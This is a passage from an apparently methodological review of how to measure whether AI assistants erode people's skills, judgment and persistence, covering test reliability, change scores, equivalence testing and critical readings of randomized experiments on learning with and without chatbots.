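Low reliability raises the required sample size by a larger factor in a trial with a baseline, because a noisy first score predicts little about the final one. The test with a reliability of 0.45 needs 1.8 times as many people as the test with a reliability of 0.80 when there is no baseline, and 2.8 times as many when there is one.

Researchers should adjust for the baseline score instead of subtracting it from the follow-up score. Subtraction multiplies the number of people needed by 2 − 2r, where r is the correlation between the two scores, so it requires more people whenever r is below 0.5. For the test with a reliability of 0.45, it would raise the number from 870 per group to about 1,080.

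Lengthening a test can be cheaper than recruiting more participants. Ellis calculates that a test has the most efficient length when its reliability equals one minus its share of the cost per participant. If researchers spend $200 on each participant, including $20 on testing, the test should have a reliability of about 0.90. If its reliability is lower, they would gain more power by adding questions and recruiting fewer people. This assumes that the new questions are as good as the old ones and that people do not tire. Trials in which people change their AI use for weeks are expensive per participant, so a long test is usually worth the cost.

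Random error in a test shrinks the standardized effect size, d, but not the average difference in points or milliseconds. Two trials that report d values of 0.13 and 0.18 may have found the same average difference with tests that differ in reliability. Readers can check this only if researchers report the raw difference and the test's reliability.

### Which people have changed?

Finding out whom AI harms requires a measure of how much more some people changed than others. The obvious measure is the final score minus the first. If scores at both waves (rounds of testing) are equally reliable and equally spread out, the general formula given by Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, becomes:

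reliability of change = (reliability − correlation between waves) ÷ (1 − correlation between waves)

For a good test with a reliability of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.70 between waves, the reliability of change is (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. As with Stroop and flanker difference scores, subtraction removes most of the differences between people but not the error. Mohiyeddini points out that this happens under conditions careful researchers try to create, with a stable test, a short interval and modest true change. If people had changed by very different amounts, so that the correlation between waves was only 0.40, the reliability of change would be 0.67.

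The reliability of change can be low even when everyone has changed. *Beyond classical metrics* explains that it is close to zero or undefined when everyone changes by the same amount, even if the measure is perfect. If an assistant lowered every manager's score by exactly three points, a trial could easily detect the average loss, but researchers could not rank the managers by how much they had lost because the losses would all be equal.

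The low reliability of measured change makes it hard to discover who is vulnerable. Suppose the true correlation between age and loss of skill is 0.30. If the measure of change has a reliability of 0.33, researchers would expect to see a correlation of about 0.17, and they would need about 260 people to detect it instead of 85. Even then, they would not know whether AI caused the older users' losses.

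In a randomized trial, researchers could compare the effect of AI on newcomers with its effect on veterans. Each effect is estimated from only half the participants, and the difference between them includes the error of both estimates. Detecting a difference of a given size therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of that size. With a reliability of 0.80 and no baseline measurement, detecting a true difference of 0.20 would take about 1,960 people per group.

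Additional waves of testing also help, because they can show how a change unfolds. Mohiyeddini recommends modeling change as a series of phases, each with its own rate. A manager's unaided writing might get worse for two months and then level off, or it might decline steadily all year. Tests in only January and December could give the same results in both cases, although the steady decline would be more worrying.

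### How far must one person's score move?

For one person, researchers can calculate the smallest change that is unlikely to be measurement error. *The reliability of repeated TMS measures in older adults* gives the usual formula:

smallest detectable change = standard error of measurement × √2 × 1.96

The √2 is there because both scores contain error, and 1.96 sets the threshold so that error alone would exceed it only 5% of the time. If the manager's score typically varies by five points by chance, it has to change by about 14 before researchers can be reasonably confident that she has changed. With a threshold this high, they would often miss a real loss. If she had truly lost 10 points, they would detect it less than a third of the time.

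In Hedge and colleagues' two studies, the Stroop effect had a standard error of 21 and 24 ms, so one person's score would have to change by about 58 or 67 ms to stand out clearly from error. That is roughly twice the true standard deviation between people, which is about 26 and 33 ms by their figures. Someone with average control would have to become worse than about 97% of the group to show a change that large.

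More reliable tests reduce the problem but do not solve it. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the smallest detectable change in one person is about 12 points at a reliability of 0.80, 9 at 0.90 and 6 at 0.95. An average loss of 0.3 standard deviations would be only three points, so a trial could show with high confidence that a group had declined without being able to identify any participant who had.

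Detecting change in one person can require a much larger change in score than detecting it in a group. *Measuring health-related quality of life in chronic headache* calculated that one patient's questionnaire score had to improve by more than 21 points, or worsen by more than 28, to be distinguishable from measurement error. For groups of patients, an improvement of about 5 points or a worsening of about 8 was enough.

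The best way to learn about one person is to test her repeatedly. If the manager took four tests before she started using the assistant and four a year later, the error in each average would be half as large, and the threshold would fall from 14 points to 7. She should take the tests in different weeks, since four tests during one bad week would share much of the same error.

Researchers who look for individuals with large changes will find some by chance. If 400 managers take a test twice and none has truly changed, about 20 will still cross the threshold, 10 of them downward. A report that 10 of the 400 showed "reliable decline" would therefore not be evidence of harm. Researchers would learn more by comparing the number who declined with the number who declined in a group that did not use the assistant.

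A similar error can occur when researchers select people by their first score. On a test with a reliability of 0.80, people who score 15 points above average should score only about 12 above average the next time, because some of them were lucky the first time. This is called regression to the mean. A company that gave its assistant to the best performers on a writing test could easily mistake the three-point drop for deskilling.

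### Practice can hide a decline

People usually do better when they take a test again. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* cites meta-analyses of cognitive tests in which scores rose by an average of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people repeated the same version, and by 0.22 or 0.23 when they took a different one. The gains were larger after short intervals but still noticeable after several years. A user whose judgment had declined by 0.20 standard deviations might therefore score higher on a retest.

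*Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* (Murray, Vollmer and colleagues, 2021) describes how to correct a person's change in score by subtracting the average gain among people who are not expected to change. In its example, a woman's score falls from 9 to 8, while healthy people gain two points from practice. Her corrected loss is three points, which exceeds the test's threshold for a reliable change, although her raw loss of one point does not. A suitable comparison group may be hard to find in AI research because so many people now use AI.

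Randomization largely solves this for average effects, since both groups get the same practice. But people who use an assistant might learn less from taking the test. The gap between the groups would then partly reflect a failure to learn, which is a real harm but not deskilling.

Parallel forms are versions of a test with different questions but comparable scores. They reduce practice effects but don't eliminate them, partly because people also learn strategies for taking the test. If the versions differ only in surface details, practice can raise scores almost as much as it does with identical questions. Someone who has worked out the bat-and-ball problem will probably not fall for the same problem about a racket and a shuttlecock. The versions may also differ slightly in difficulty, so researchers should randomize which one people take first.

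Researchers can also have people practice before the baseline test, because gains from practice eventually level off. That could work for a test of writing or calibration, but it would be a poor choice for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is useful only while its wrong answers are still tempting.

### When people use a scale differently

A questionnaire can change in meaning even when its wording stays the same. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* describes "initial elevation", in which people's first answers are higher than their later ones for no apparent reason. Four studies found small to medium effects for negative feelings and other momentary states, though the evidence is not entirely consistent. If researchers surveyed lonely people from the day they downloaded a companion app, reported loneliness might fall even if the app did nothing. A comparison group that answered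 the same surveys would reveal this.

The standards people use to rate themselves can also change. In *Large studies reveal how reference bias limits policy applications of self-report measures*, Lira, O'Brien and colleagues (2022) examined 206,589 students at 562 Mexican high schools. Controlling for their own grades and school, students rated themselves as less persistent when their schoolmates had better grades. In another study, of 15 American schools, the schools where students rated their self-control higher on average had lower college graduation rates. But schools where students did more arithmetic on a task that let them choose between arithmetic and games had higher graduation rates. These studies are observational, so something other than students' standards may have contributed to the results.

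An intervention can also change the standards people use to judge themselves. Lira and colleagues describe a study in which people rated their interviewing skills before and after training, then rated again how good they had been at the start. They rated their starting skills lower in hindsight than they had before the training. Outside judges' ratings agreed better with the improvement people saw in hindsight than with the difference between their before and after ratings.

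Something similar could happen if researchers asked the manager to give up her assistant for two months. She might discover how quickly she abandons a difficult email, and rate her persistence lower than before even if it had improved. Randomization would not remove this bias, because only the people who gave up the assistant would make this discovery. The researchers could ask her to rate her earlier self again, but she may assume that giving up AI helped. It would be safer to ask how many emails she drafted alone that week, or to count them.

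Researchers can test for some of these shifts statistically. They model each answer on a questionnaire as:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

A questionnaire item's loading describes how strongly the item reflects the trait, and its intercept is the expected answer at a fixed reference level of the trait. Researchers fit one model in which these numbers can differ between survey waves and another in which they must stay the same. If the second model fits about as well, the scale has measurement invariance, and a change in average scores is easier to interpret.

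Suppose an AI dependence scale includes the item "I get a draft from AI before I try a task myself." During the study, the manager's employer installs an email program that drafts every reply automatically. People who are no more dependent than before will agree with the item more strongly, so its intercept will rise. If the other items have not shifted, researchers can detect this and either let that item's intercept vary or leave the item out. But if people become stricter about every item to the same degree, the test cannot distinguish their new standards from a real change in the trait. Two total scores cannot reveal such shifts, as Mohiyeddini correctly argues, and even a better model reveals only some of them.

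### Can a stable questionnaire register harm?

Scores on questionnaires designed to measure stable traits, such as the UPPS-P, may barely change when people get worse, although Hedge and colleagues note that some studies have used these questionnaires to measure change.

In *The Stability of Self-Control in a Population Representative Study*, Cobb-Clark, Kong and Schildberg-Hörisch (2021) gave a 13-item version of the Self-Control Scale to 1,237 German adults in 2017 and again in 2020. Scores run from 13 to 65. The average changed by −0.01 points, and people's scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.68. Changes were unrelated to events such as losing a job, divorce or a death in the family, or to how long people had been exposed to the pandemic.

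Cobb-Clark and colleagues conclude that self-control is stable in adults. They may be right, but a scale that asks people what they are generally like could also show stability if their behavior had changed and their view of themselves had not. If losing a job does not change scores on the scale, six weeks of using a chatbot is unlikely to change them much.

Individuals may also have changed even though the average was stable. Their changes in score had a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If the scale's reliability is 0.80, the formula for change scores implies that more than a third of the variance in those changes reflected real change rather than measurement error, with some people improving and others getting worse.

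Researchers could make such a scale more sensitive by asking people about the past week instead of how they usually behave. They should also check that scores change when self-control is known to vary. For example, people who have just relapsed after giving up smoking should score differently than they did a month earlier. If they don't, the scale is a poor choice for a trial of AI use, however reliable it is.

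### What does it take to show that AI did no harm?

A statistically nonsignificant result does not show that there is no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and nearly all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

Suppose a trial with 100 people per group estimates that an assistant lowers judgment by 0.05 standard deviations (d = 0.05), with a 90% confidence interval from a benefit of 0.18 to a harm of 0.28. This result establishes neither harm nor safety. With 1,000 people per group and the same estimate, the interval would run from a benefit of 0.02 to a harm of 0.12, which would rule out a harm of 0.20. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends calling a result inconclusive when the interval still includes effects of practical importance.

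In equivalence testing, researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about before they see the data. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between a benefit of that size and a harm of that size, they can conclude that any effect is too small to matter by that standard. Lakens calculates that, even if the true effect is zero, a study needs 429 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction, and 1,713 per group for effects of 0.1.

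Those sample sizes are based on the observed d, so a less reliable test requires more people. To rule out a true effect of 0.20 using a test with a reliability of 0.45, researchers have to exclude an observed d of 0.13, which takes about 950 people per group. If they exclude only an observed d of 0.20 on the same test, they may declare an assistant safe when the true harm could be as large as 0.30.

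The choice of threshold matters as much as the sample size. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from research on back pain, where patients mark their pain on a 100 mm line. It takes a difference of 9 mm for them to say they feel "slightly better" instead of the same. Researchers studying the manager's writing could similarly find out how much worse an email has to be before clients notice.

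Researchers choose other thresholds by convention or for convenience. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), which surveyed 1,131 users of the companion service Character.AI, based its threshold, a standardized coefficient of 0.10, on earlier research on technology and well-being. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* reports a randomized trial that ruled out an average change of half a letter grade in employees' performance reviews. That is much stronger evidence than a nonsignificant difference, but an employer might also care about a change of a quarter of a grade.

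A loss too small for one user to notice could still matter across a population. If judgment scores follow a bell curve and everyone's score drops by 0.10 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations below the original average rises from 2.3% to 2.9%. Among a billion users, about six million more people would have judgment that poor. A regulator might therefore reasonably want to rule out smaller effects than an individual deciding whether to use an assistant would.

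A narrow interval around zero is also convincing evidence of little change only if the measure can detect change. From Cobb-Clark and colleagues' figures, the 90% interval for the average change in self-control over three years is about −0.3 to 0.3 points, or less than 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. That rules out all but a very small average change in how Germans answered the questionnaire, but how often they gave in to temptation could still have changed.

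## How do people perform once AI help is taken away?

To measure how people perform once AI help is taken away, researchers can randomly assign them to practice a task with or without AI, then give everyone the same unassisted test.

A gap in average scores then estimates the effect of practicing with the AI, but it doesn't show whether the AI's users learned less, got worse or tried less hard. For example, new managers might average 60 on a writing test before they practice. Afterward, those who practiced alone average 70, and those who practiced with an assistant average 63 without it. The assistant's users improved but seem to have learned less. If they had averaged 57 instead, they would be 13 points behind, and three of those points would be a decline from their starting score. They might also be able to write emails worth 70 but hand in hasty ones because they resent losing the assistant.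 Researchers need an equally hard test before practice to distinguish a failure to learn from a decline, and they need to measure effort separately.

Scores during AI-assisted practice are a poor guide to how people perform without AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, AI has repeatedly been found to raise performance while people use it but leave their later unaided ability unchanged or lower. It also reports that the result varies a lot with how people interact with the AI.

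### Fractions and reading

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Grace Liu and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 1,222 Americans from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay.

The first experiment had 354 participants, who worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. A randomly chosen 191 of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared, and everyone got three more problems. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers. On those three problems, people who had used AI solved 57% and people who had worked alone solved 74% (d = −0.45). The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11% (d = 0.27).

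But the researchers' exclusions favored the group without AI. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they removed anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. People in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. These rules removed 43 of the 163 people without AI (26%) but only 6 of the 191 with it (3%). If the groups were alike at the start, about 44 people who would have failed on their own stayed in the AI group. If those 44 solved a fifth of the test problems, and everyone else in the AI group did as well as the people without AI, the AI group's average would be 61%. AI use would then account for only four points of the 17-point gap.

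Liu and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy fraction problems alone, before learning which group they were in, and the researchers removed those who solved none. The two groups lost similar shares of people, 12% with AI and 13% without. The researchers also gave the group without AI a sidebar of worked examples and took it away before the test, so that both groups saw the screen change.

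The effect shrank by more than half. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the others solved 77% (d = −0.20, with a 95% interval from −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group skipped 10% and the others skipped 7%, but this difference was not statistically significant (d = 0.10, from −0.07 to 0.26). These estimates are better than the earlier ones because they come from more people and avoid the earlier flaw.

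The third experiment used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants read two short texts and chose how the writer of one would respond to the other. The 168 participants answered five practice questions, either with or without AI, and then three more without it. Those who had practiced with AI solved 76% of the final questions, compared with 89% for the others (d = −0.42). They also skipped more of them, 8% compared with 1% (d = 0.42). Answers given in under five seconds counted as skips because that was too fast to have read the texts.

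A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so the two measures overlap. Dividing the share solved by the share attempted gives a rough success rate for the problems people tried.

| Experiment | Solved, AI and no AI | Skipped, AI and no AI | Solved among those attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% and 74% | 20% and 11% | 71% and 83% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% and 77% | 10% and 7% | 79% and 83% |
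| Reading | 76% and 89% | 8% and 1% | 83% and 90% |

Skipping explains only part of each gap. People who had used AI also got fewer answers right when they tried.

The materials suggest two more reasons for caution about the fraction results. First, one of the three test problems was identical to a practice problem. People without AI had already worked through it or had seen the solution after getting it wrong, whereas many AI users had probably just copied the answer, so the test partly measured what people remembered from ten minutes earlier. Second, the instructions in the repeat urged only the people without AI to use pen and paper and take their time. If they kept doing so on the last three problems, some of the six-point gap may reflect that advice.

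### Did asking for answers do the damage?

At the end of the repeated fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Solved on the test | Skipped on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available | 277 | 77% | 7% |

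Participants chose whether to ask the AI for answers or hints, so the results do not establish that answers do harm and hints do none. A participant who wanted to finish quickly would tend to copy answers while the AI was available and skip problems once it was gone, even if copying had no effect on her.

The people who ignored the AI solved 89% of the test problems, compared with 77% for the group that had no AI, even though both groups practiced in nearly the same way. A sidebar they didn't use is very unlikely to have made them better at fractions. More likely, people who turn down ready-made answers are unusually able or motivated. The 65% score for people who took the answers probably partly reflects lower ability or motivation.

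The groups did not differ significantly on the three easy problems at the start, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that they were similar in skill and motivation. This is a weak check on either, because many people solved all three, and someone willing to do three easy problems may not be willing to do 14. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this analysis is not necessarily causal. To find out whether direct answers cause the harm, researchers have to randomly assign who gets an AI that gives them.

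### What does a skipped problem measure?

Skipping probably depends partly on ability. Liu and colleagues call it "a clear measure of motivation and persistence, independent of ability," because wrong answers carried no penalty, but a person who has forgotten how to divide fractions has more reason to skip a division problem than one who remembers. If AI users learned less from practice, they might skip more for that reason alone.

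The AI users may also have given up because they were annoyed at losing a tool that had been doing their work for them. The people without AI lost only a panel of examples they had already seen. If annoyance was the cause, the effect could fade within the hour. Liu and colleagues propose a longer-lasting effect in which people who watch an AI finish in seconds come to expect tasks to be quick, so working alone feels harder than it did before.

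Skipping may instead have been sensible. The first experiment paid participants $2.60 for about 13 minutes of work, whatever they answered. Anyone who saw no value in practicing fractions could earn the same money in less time by skipping. The people without AI had the same incentive, but they hadn't just seen that a machine could do the task.

Researchers could test these explanations separately. If they gave the final problems a day later, annoyance should have faded, but changed expectations might remain. If they paid for correct answers, people who had skipped to save time should start trying. They could also measure persistence by recording how long people worked before skipping, because the skip rate counts giving up after four seconds the same as giving up after four minutes.

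Liu and colleagues do not report how reliable the skip rate is. A rough estimate is possible from the averages and standard deviations they give. For three problems of equal difficulty, a standard formula is:

reliability = 1.5 × (1 − *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (3 × variance of the skip rate))

Here *p* is the average skip rate. For the AI group in the repeated fraction experiment, *p* is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.26, which gives a reliability of about 0.83. Reliability is between 0.88 and 0.89 for the other groups in the fraction experiments and about 0.7 for the groups in the reading experiment.

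Those figures are surprisingly high for three problems, but they measure consistency over a few minutes. Someone who decides to quit will skip all three, so the formula may be counting one decision three times. Nobody has shown that the same people would skip next week. The score also can't distinguish most participants from one another, because with an average of 10% and only three problems, at least two thirds of the AI group must have skipped none. The skip rate can show that more people in one group gave up, but it is a poor way to identify the people AI has made less persistent.

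### Learning something new

Most adults who do fraction problems in an online study have learned fractions before. In two other experiments, people were learning new material, so a low score there is easier to interpret.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of AI use among high-school mathematics students in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *unrestricted generative ai harms high school math learning*, the study involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. Some students practiced with "GPT Base", which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Others used "GPT Tutor", which had input from teachers and, according to Knowledge at Wharton, gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only their books and notes.

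During practice, GPT Base raised students' grades by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. Once the AI was gone, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this loss. The researchers decided which AI each student got, so the trial is much better evidence that an AI's design matters than the comparison of people who chose answers or hints. But the two versions differed in more than one way, so the trial can't show whether the hints or the teachers' input made the difference.

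In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

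The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of a possible 27 (d = −0.74). With only 26 people in each group, the 95% interval for d runs from about −1.3 to −0.2. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, which fits the fact that the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. This is worrying because people who supervise AI-written code need this skill most.

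Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four programmers who left all the coding to it averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write code and then asked it about the code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and again the programmers chose their own approach.

Some participants in online experiments use AI even when told not to. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of those told not to use it did so anyway, and in another, with stricter warnings, about 25% did. Shen and Tamkin switched to a different recruitment platform and recorded participants' screens, while Liu and colleagues relied on asking people not to use other AI tools. If some people in the group without AI secretly used it on the final problems, the reported gap is too large. The gap is too small if they used it only during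 practice, because they also missed out on unaided practice.

### A week and 45 days later

All of the experiments by Liu and colleagues and by Shen and Tamkin tested participants immediately after the AI-assisted work. People forget a great deal within days, and irritation at losing a tool may fade even faster, so a later test would better measure lasting effects.

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) brought 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States into supervised computer labs. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT or any other AI. Everyone took a short test without AI right afterward, and 204 of them came back about a week later for a longer test and another essay, again without AI.

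Here, students who had been free to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the immediate test and 5.1 points higher a week later, a gain of 0.27 standard deviations both times. Only about 68% of them used it. Assuming access made no difference to those who didn't use it, the immediate gain for those who did was about 0.40 standard deviations. Their later essays were also clearer and more relevant to the question, although the gain in overall quality was not statistically significant.

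Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating. Students with AI access were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could explain up to about a third of the gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the scores a week later, on a test with different questions.

The researchers also used the chat logs to separate students who had AI do the work (automation) from those who worked with it (augmentation). Automation users' essays scored 0.54 standard deviations above the control group's while they had AI, but only 0.02 above a week later. On the later knowledge test, automation users scored 0.19 standard deviations above the control group and augmentation users 0.29 above. The 0.19 difference could easily be chance, and the two figures are too close to show that augmentation works better. Here too, students chose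 how to use the AI.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, found the opposite after a longer gap. He gave 120 business students in Brazil two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence, randomly assigning them to use ChatGPT or only traditional sources. About 45 days later, he gave them a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT users got 57.5% right and the others 68.5% (d = −0.68, interval −0.24 to −1.12).

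Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, but the kinds of students who dropped out may have differed. Barcaui did not monitor whether the traditional group avoided AI. Each student had prepared one topic, but the test covered all the topics, so scores depended partly on material the student had not researched.

He also argues that the ChatGPT users forgot faster, and illustrates this with two forgetting curves. The data can't support that claim, because neither group was tested at the start of the 45 days and the curves are based on the assumption that both began at 100%. The ChatGPT users may have forgotten more or learned less in the first place.

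### Why do the results conflict?

In the table, a negative number means that people who had used AI did worse without it.

| What people worked on | People tested | When | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | Immediately | −0.45, probably inflated |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Reading | 168 | Immediately | −0.42 |
| School mathematics with GPT Base | Nearly 1,000 in three groups | After practice | −0.19 |
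| A programming library | 52 | Immediately | −0.74 |
| Blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing | 211, then 204 | Immediately and a week later | +0.27 both times |
| Topics in artificial intelligence | 85 | 45 days later | −0.68 |

The figure for school mathematics comes from Contractor and Reyes, who compared their results with 22 estimates from 13 other randomized experiments, which showed an average gain of 0.18. Many of those experiments used AI tutors built for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when students use an ordinary chatbot. In the two largest experiments in the table, with hundreds of people in each group, the loss was about 0.2. The biggest losses come from the smallest studies, where chance has more influence. For example, Shen and Tamkin's pilot with 20 people gave a d of 1.7, more than twice what they later found with 52.

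Chance doesn't easily explain the difference between a gain of 0.27 after a week and a loss of 0.68 after 45 days, because the two intervals do not overlap. The most convincing explanation is how long the students worked. Contractor and Reyes's students were in a lab with little else to do, and they spent as long on the task with AI as without it. They used the time that AI saved on drafting to read and search. Barcaui's students could stop when they liked, and those with ChatGPT reported studying for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for the others.

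When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 1.10 to 0.65 points on a ten-point scale, which suggests that study time explains only part of the loss. The adjustment is shaky because students reported their own hours and the paper's averages and standard deviations imply a test statistic of about 11, not the reported 4.9. More fundamentally, if ChatGPT leads people to study less, the lost study time is part of its effect. Contractor and Reyes accept this point and say that the gains they found do not imply that widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

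How people perform without AI also depends on whether it had been doing the part of the work they are tested on. GPT-5 could solve entire fraction problems, and the test was more fraction problems. ChatGPT could write an essay about carbon capture, but the test measured how well students understood the topic, and they most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts. The new manager might learn much more by asking her assistant why an apology should come before an explanation than by having it write the apology.

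Some tests cover only the problem people have just solved with AI. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomized experiment in which participants lost access to the AI assistant, then answered questions about the task and the cause they had proposed for a problem in it. Earlier AI use did no detectable harm and modestly helped less educated participants. But people could do well on such questions by remembering what the AI had told them. The paper calls the benefit "carry over" instead of learning because nobody had to solve a new problem that needed the same skill.

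### Brain activity while writing with ChatGPT

The most famous study of AI and thinking is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025). Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used scalp electrodes to record brain activity in 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The researchers estimated connectivity, which is roughly how strongly the signal at one electrode predicts the signal at another, and found that it was lowest in people using ChatGPT.

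Lower brain connectivity while people write with ChatGPT is not evidence of lasting decline. We would expect a writer's brain to do less if ChatGPT is composing the sentences. Higher connectivity is also not always better, since connectivity could fall because a task has become easy.

A final session came closer to an unassisted test. Eighteen participants returned and swapped conditions, so those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tools wrote with it. Only the first group was tested without AI after using it, and it included only some of the 18 people. Its members were also writing without help for the first time in the study, while the no-tools group had already done so three times. Lower connectivity in the ChatGPT users could reflect that difference in practice. Liu and colleagues cite the study as an example of evidence limited by a small sample.

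### Failure to learn, lost skill or lost motivation?

Unassisted tests are best at showing that people failed to learn something. Nobody in Shen and Tamkin's experiment knew Trio beforehand, so the AI group cannot have lost the ability to use it. That experiment and the school trial by Bastani and colleagues are good evidence that people learn less when an AI does the work they are supposed to be practicing. Contractor and Reyes provide good evidence that this is not inevitable, even with an ordinary chatbot. It is much less certain how much of the loss in learning lasts, because Barcaui's study is the only one here that found a loss after more than a few hours.

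None of these experiments establishes deskilling, the loss of a skill people already had. The fraction experiments come closest, since most participants already knew some fractions. In the repeat, the AI group's score fell about four percentage points from the opening problems to the final test, while the other group's rose about one point. But the final problems were harder, and the AI group had missed the practice that prepared the others for them. It seems unlikely that 15 minutes with GPT-5 made anyone forget how to add fractions. To test for deskilling, researchers would have to measure the skill of experienced people and then have some of them use AI for long enough that the skill could fade. There is some evidence on doctors' performance after AI was introduced into their work, but it does not come from randomized experiments.

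People are probably somewhat more likely to give up in the minutes after they lose access to AI, though the evidence on motivation is only suggestive. Averaging the skip-rate results from the repeated fraction experiment and the reading experiment, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives a d of about 0.17, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.32. But the two results are quite different, and the average could reflect annoyance, weaker skills or a wish to be finished as easily as a loss of persistence. To learn whether people still give up sooner a week later, researchers would need trials in which people use AI repeatedly and are tested after a break.

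## What have randomized trials lasting weeks found?

To study sustained AI use, researchers have run randomized trials that either give people an AI to use for several weeks or take away one they already use. The second kind is called a deactivation experiment.

Trials that assign people to start using an assistant and trials that assign users to stop (deactivation trials) measure different effects. Suppose researchers ask managers who have never used an assistant to write their difficult emails with one for a month, and compare them with managers who carry on alone. This estimates the effect of telling newcomers to use AI. If researchers instead pay managers who have relied on an assistant for three years to do without it for a month, they estimate the effect of stopping on established users. The second effect need not be the reverse of the first, because a skill that faded over three years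 may not come back in four weeks. A deactivation trial could therefore find no improvement even if the assistant had badly weakened the managers' writing.

Most of the larger trials that give people AI compare one kind of AI with another, so they can't show whether using AI is worse than going without it.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. About 84% of participants said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. A Chrome extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. OpenAI funded participants' pay through a grant but had no role in the design or analysis.

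Participants filled in a survey before the two-week trial, four during it, and a follow-up two weeks after it ended. They also answered eleven short daily surveys. The table shows how the 14-day group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations, after adjusting for each group's starting scores.

| Outcome | During the two weeks | Two weeks after AI returned |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | −0.16 |
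| Emotional state | Not significant | 0.08, not significant |
| Psychological well-being | Not significant | 0.07, not significant |
| Feeling competent | Not significant at the end | 0.18 |
| Feeling autonomous | Not significant at the end | 0.18 |
| Social support | 0.10 | Not measured |
| In-person interactions | 0.18 | Not measured |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.14, not significant | Not measured |
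| Daily working time | −0.05, not significant | Not measured |

The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. Its p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect effects of at least 0.3. The larger figure at follow-up does not show that the effect grew, because only 442 people answered that survey, the statistical method was different, and the two intervals overlap widely.

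People may have felt less lonely because they interacted with more people. In the daily surveys, the 14-day group reported interacting with more people each day than the one-day group, by 0.15 standard deviations, and the gap widened as the trial went on. The average difference in time spent socializing was not statistically significant, but it also grew over the two weeks. When asked at the end how their social interactions had changed, about 42% of the 14-day group described an improvement and another 42% described little or no change. About 8% said they had turned to other people for help or interaction that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as by asking relatives for recipes.

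Asking other people for help instead of an assistant may reduce loneliness without restoring any skill. A manager, for example, gets no more practice if her deputy takes over the work the assistant was doing. A trial that has people stop using an assistant and then measures their skill would therefore have to record who did the work instead.

### Did the trial measure judgment or self-control?

Zhao and colleagues measured how long people worked but did not test their judgment or the quality of their work, so the trial cannot show whether anyone wrote, reasoned or decided better without AI.

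The questionnaire measured how competent people felt, so the rise in competence does not show that they recovered any skill. The difference was not significant at the end of the two weeks without AI and appeared only after people could use AI again. They may have been proud of having managed without it, or relieved to have it back.

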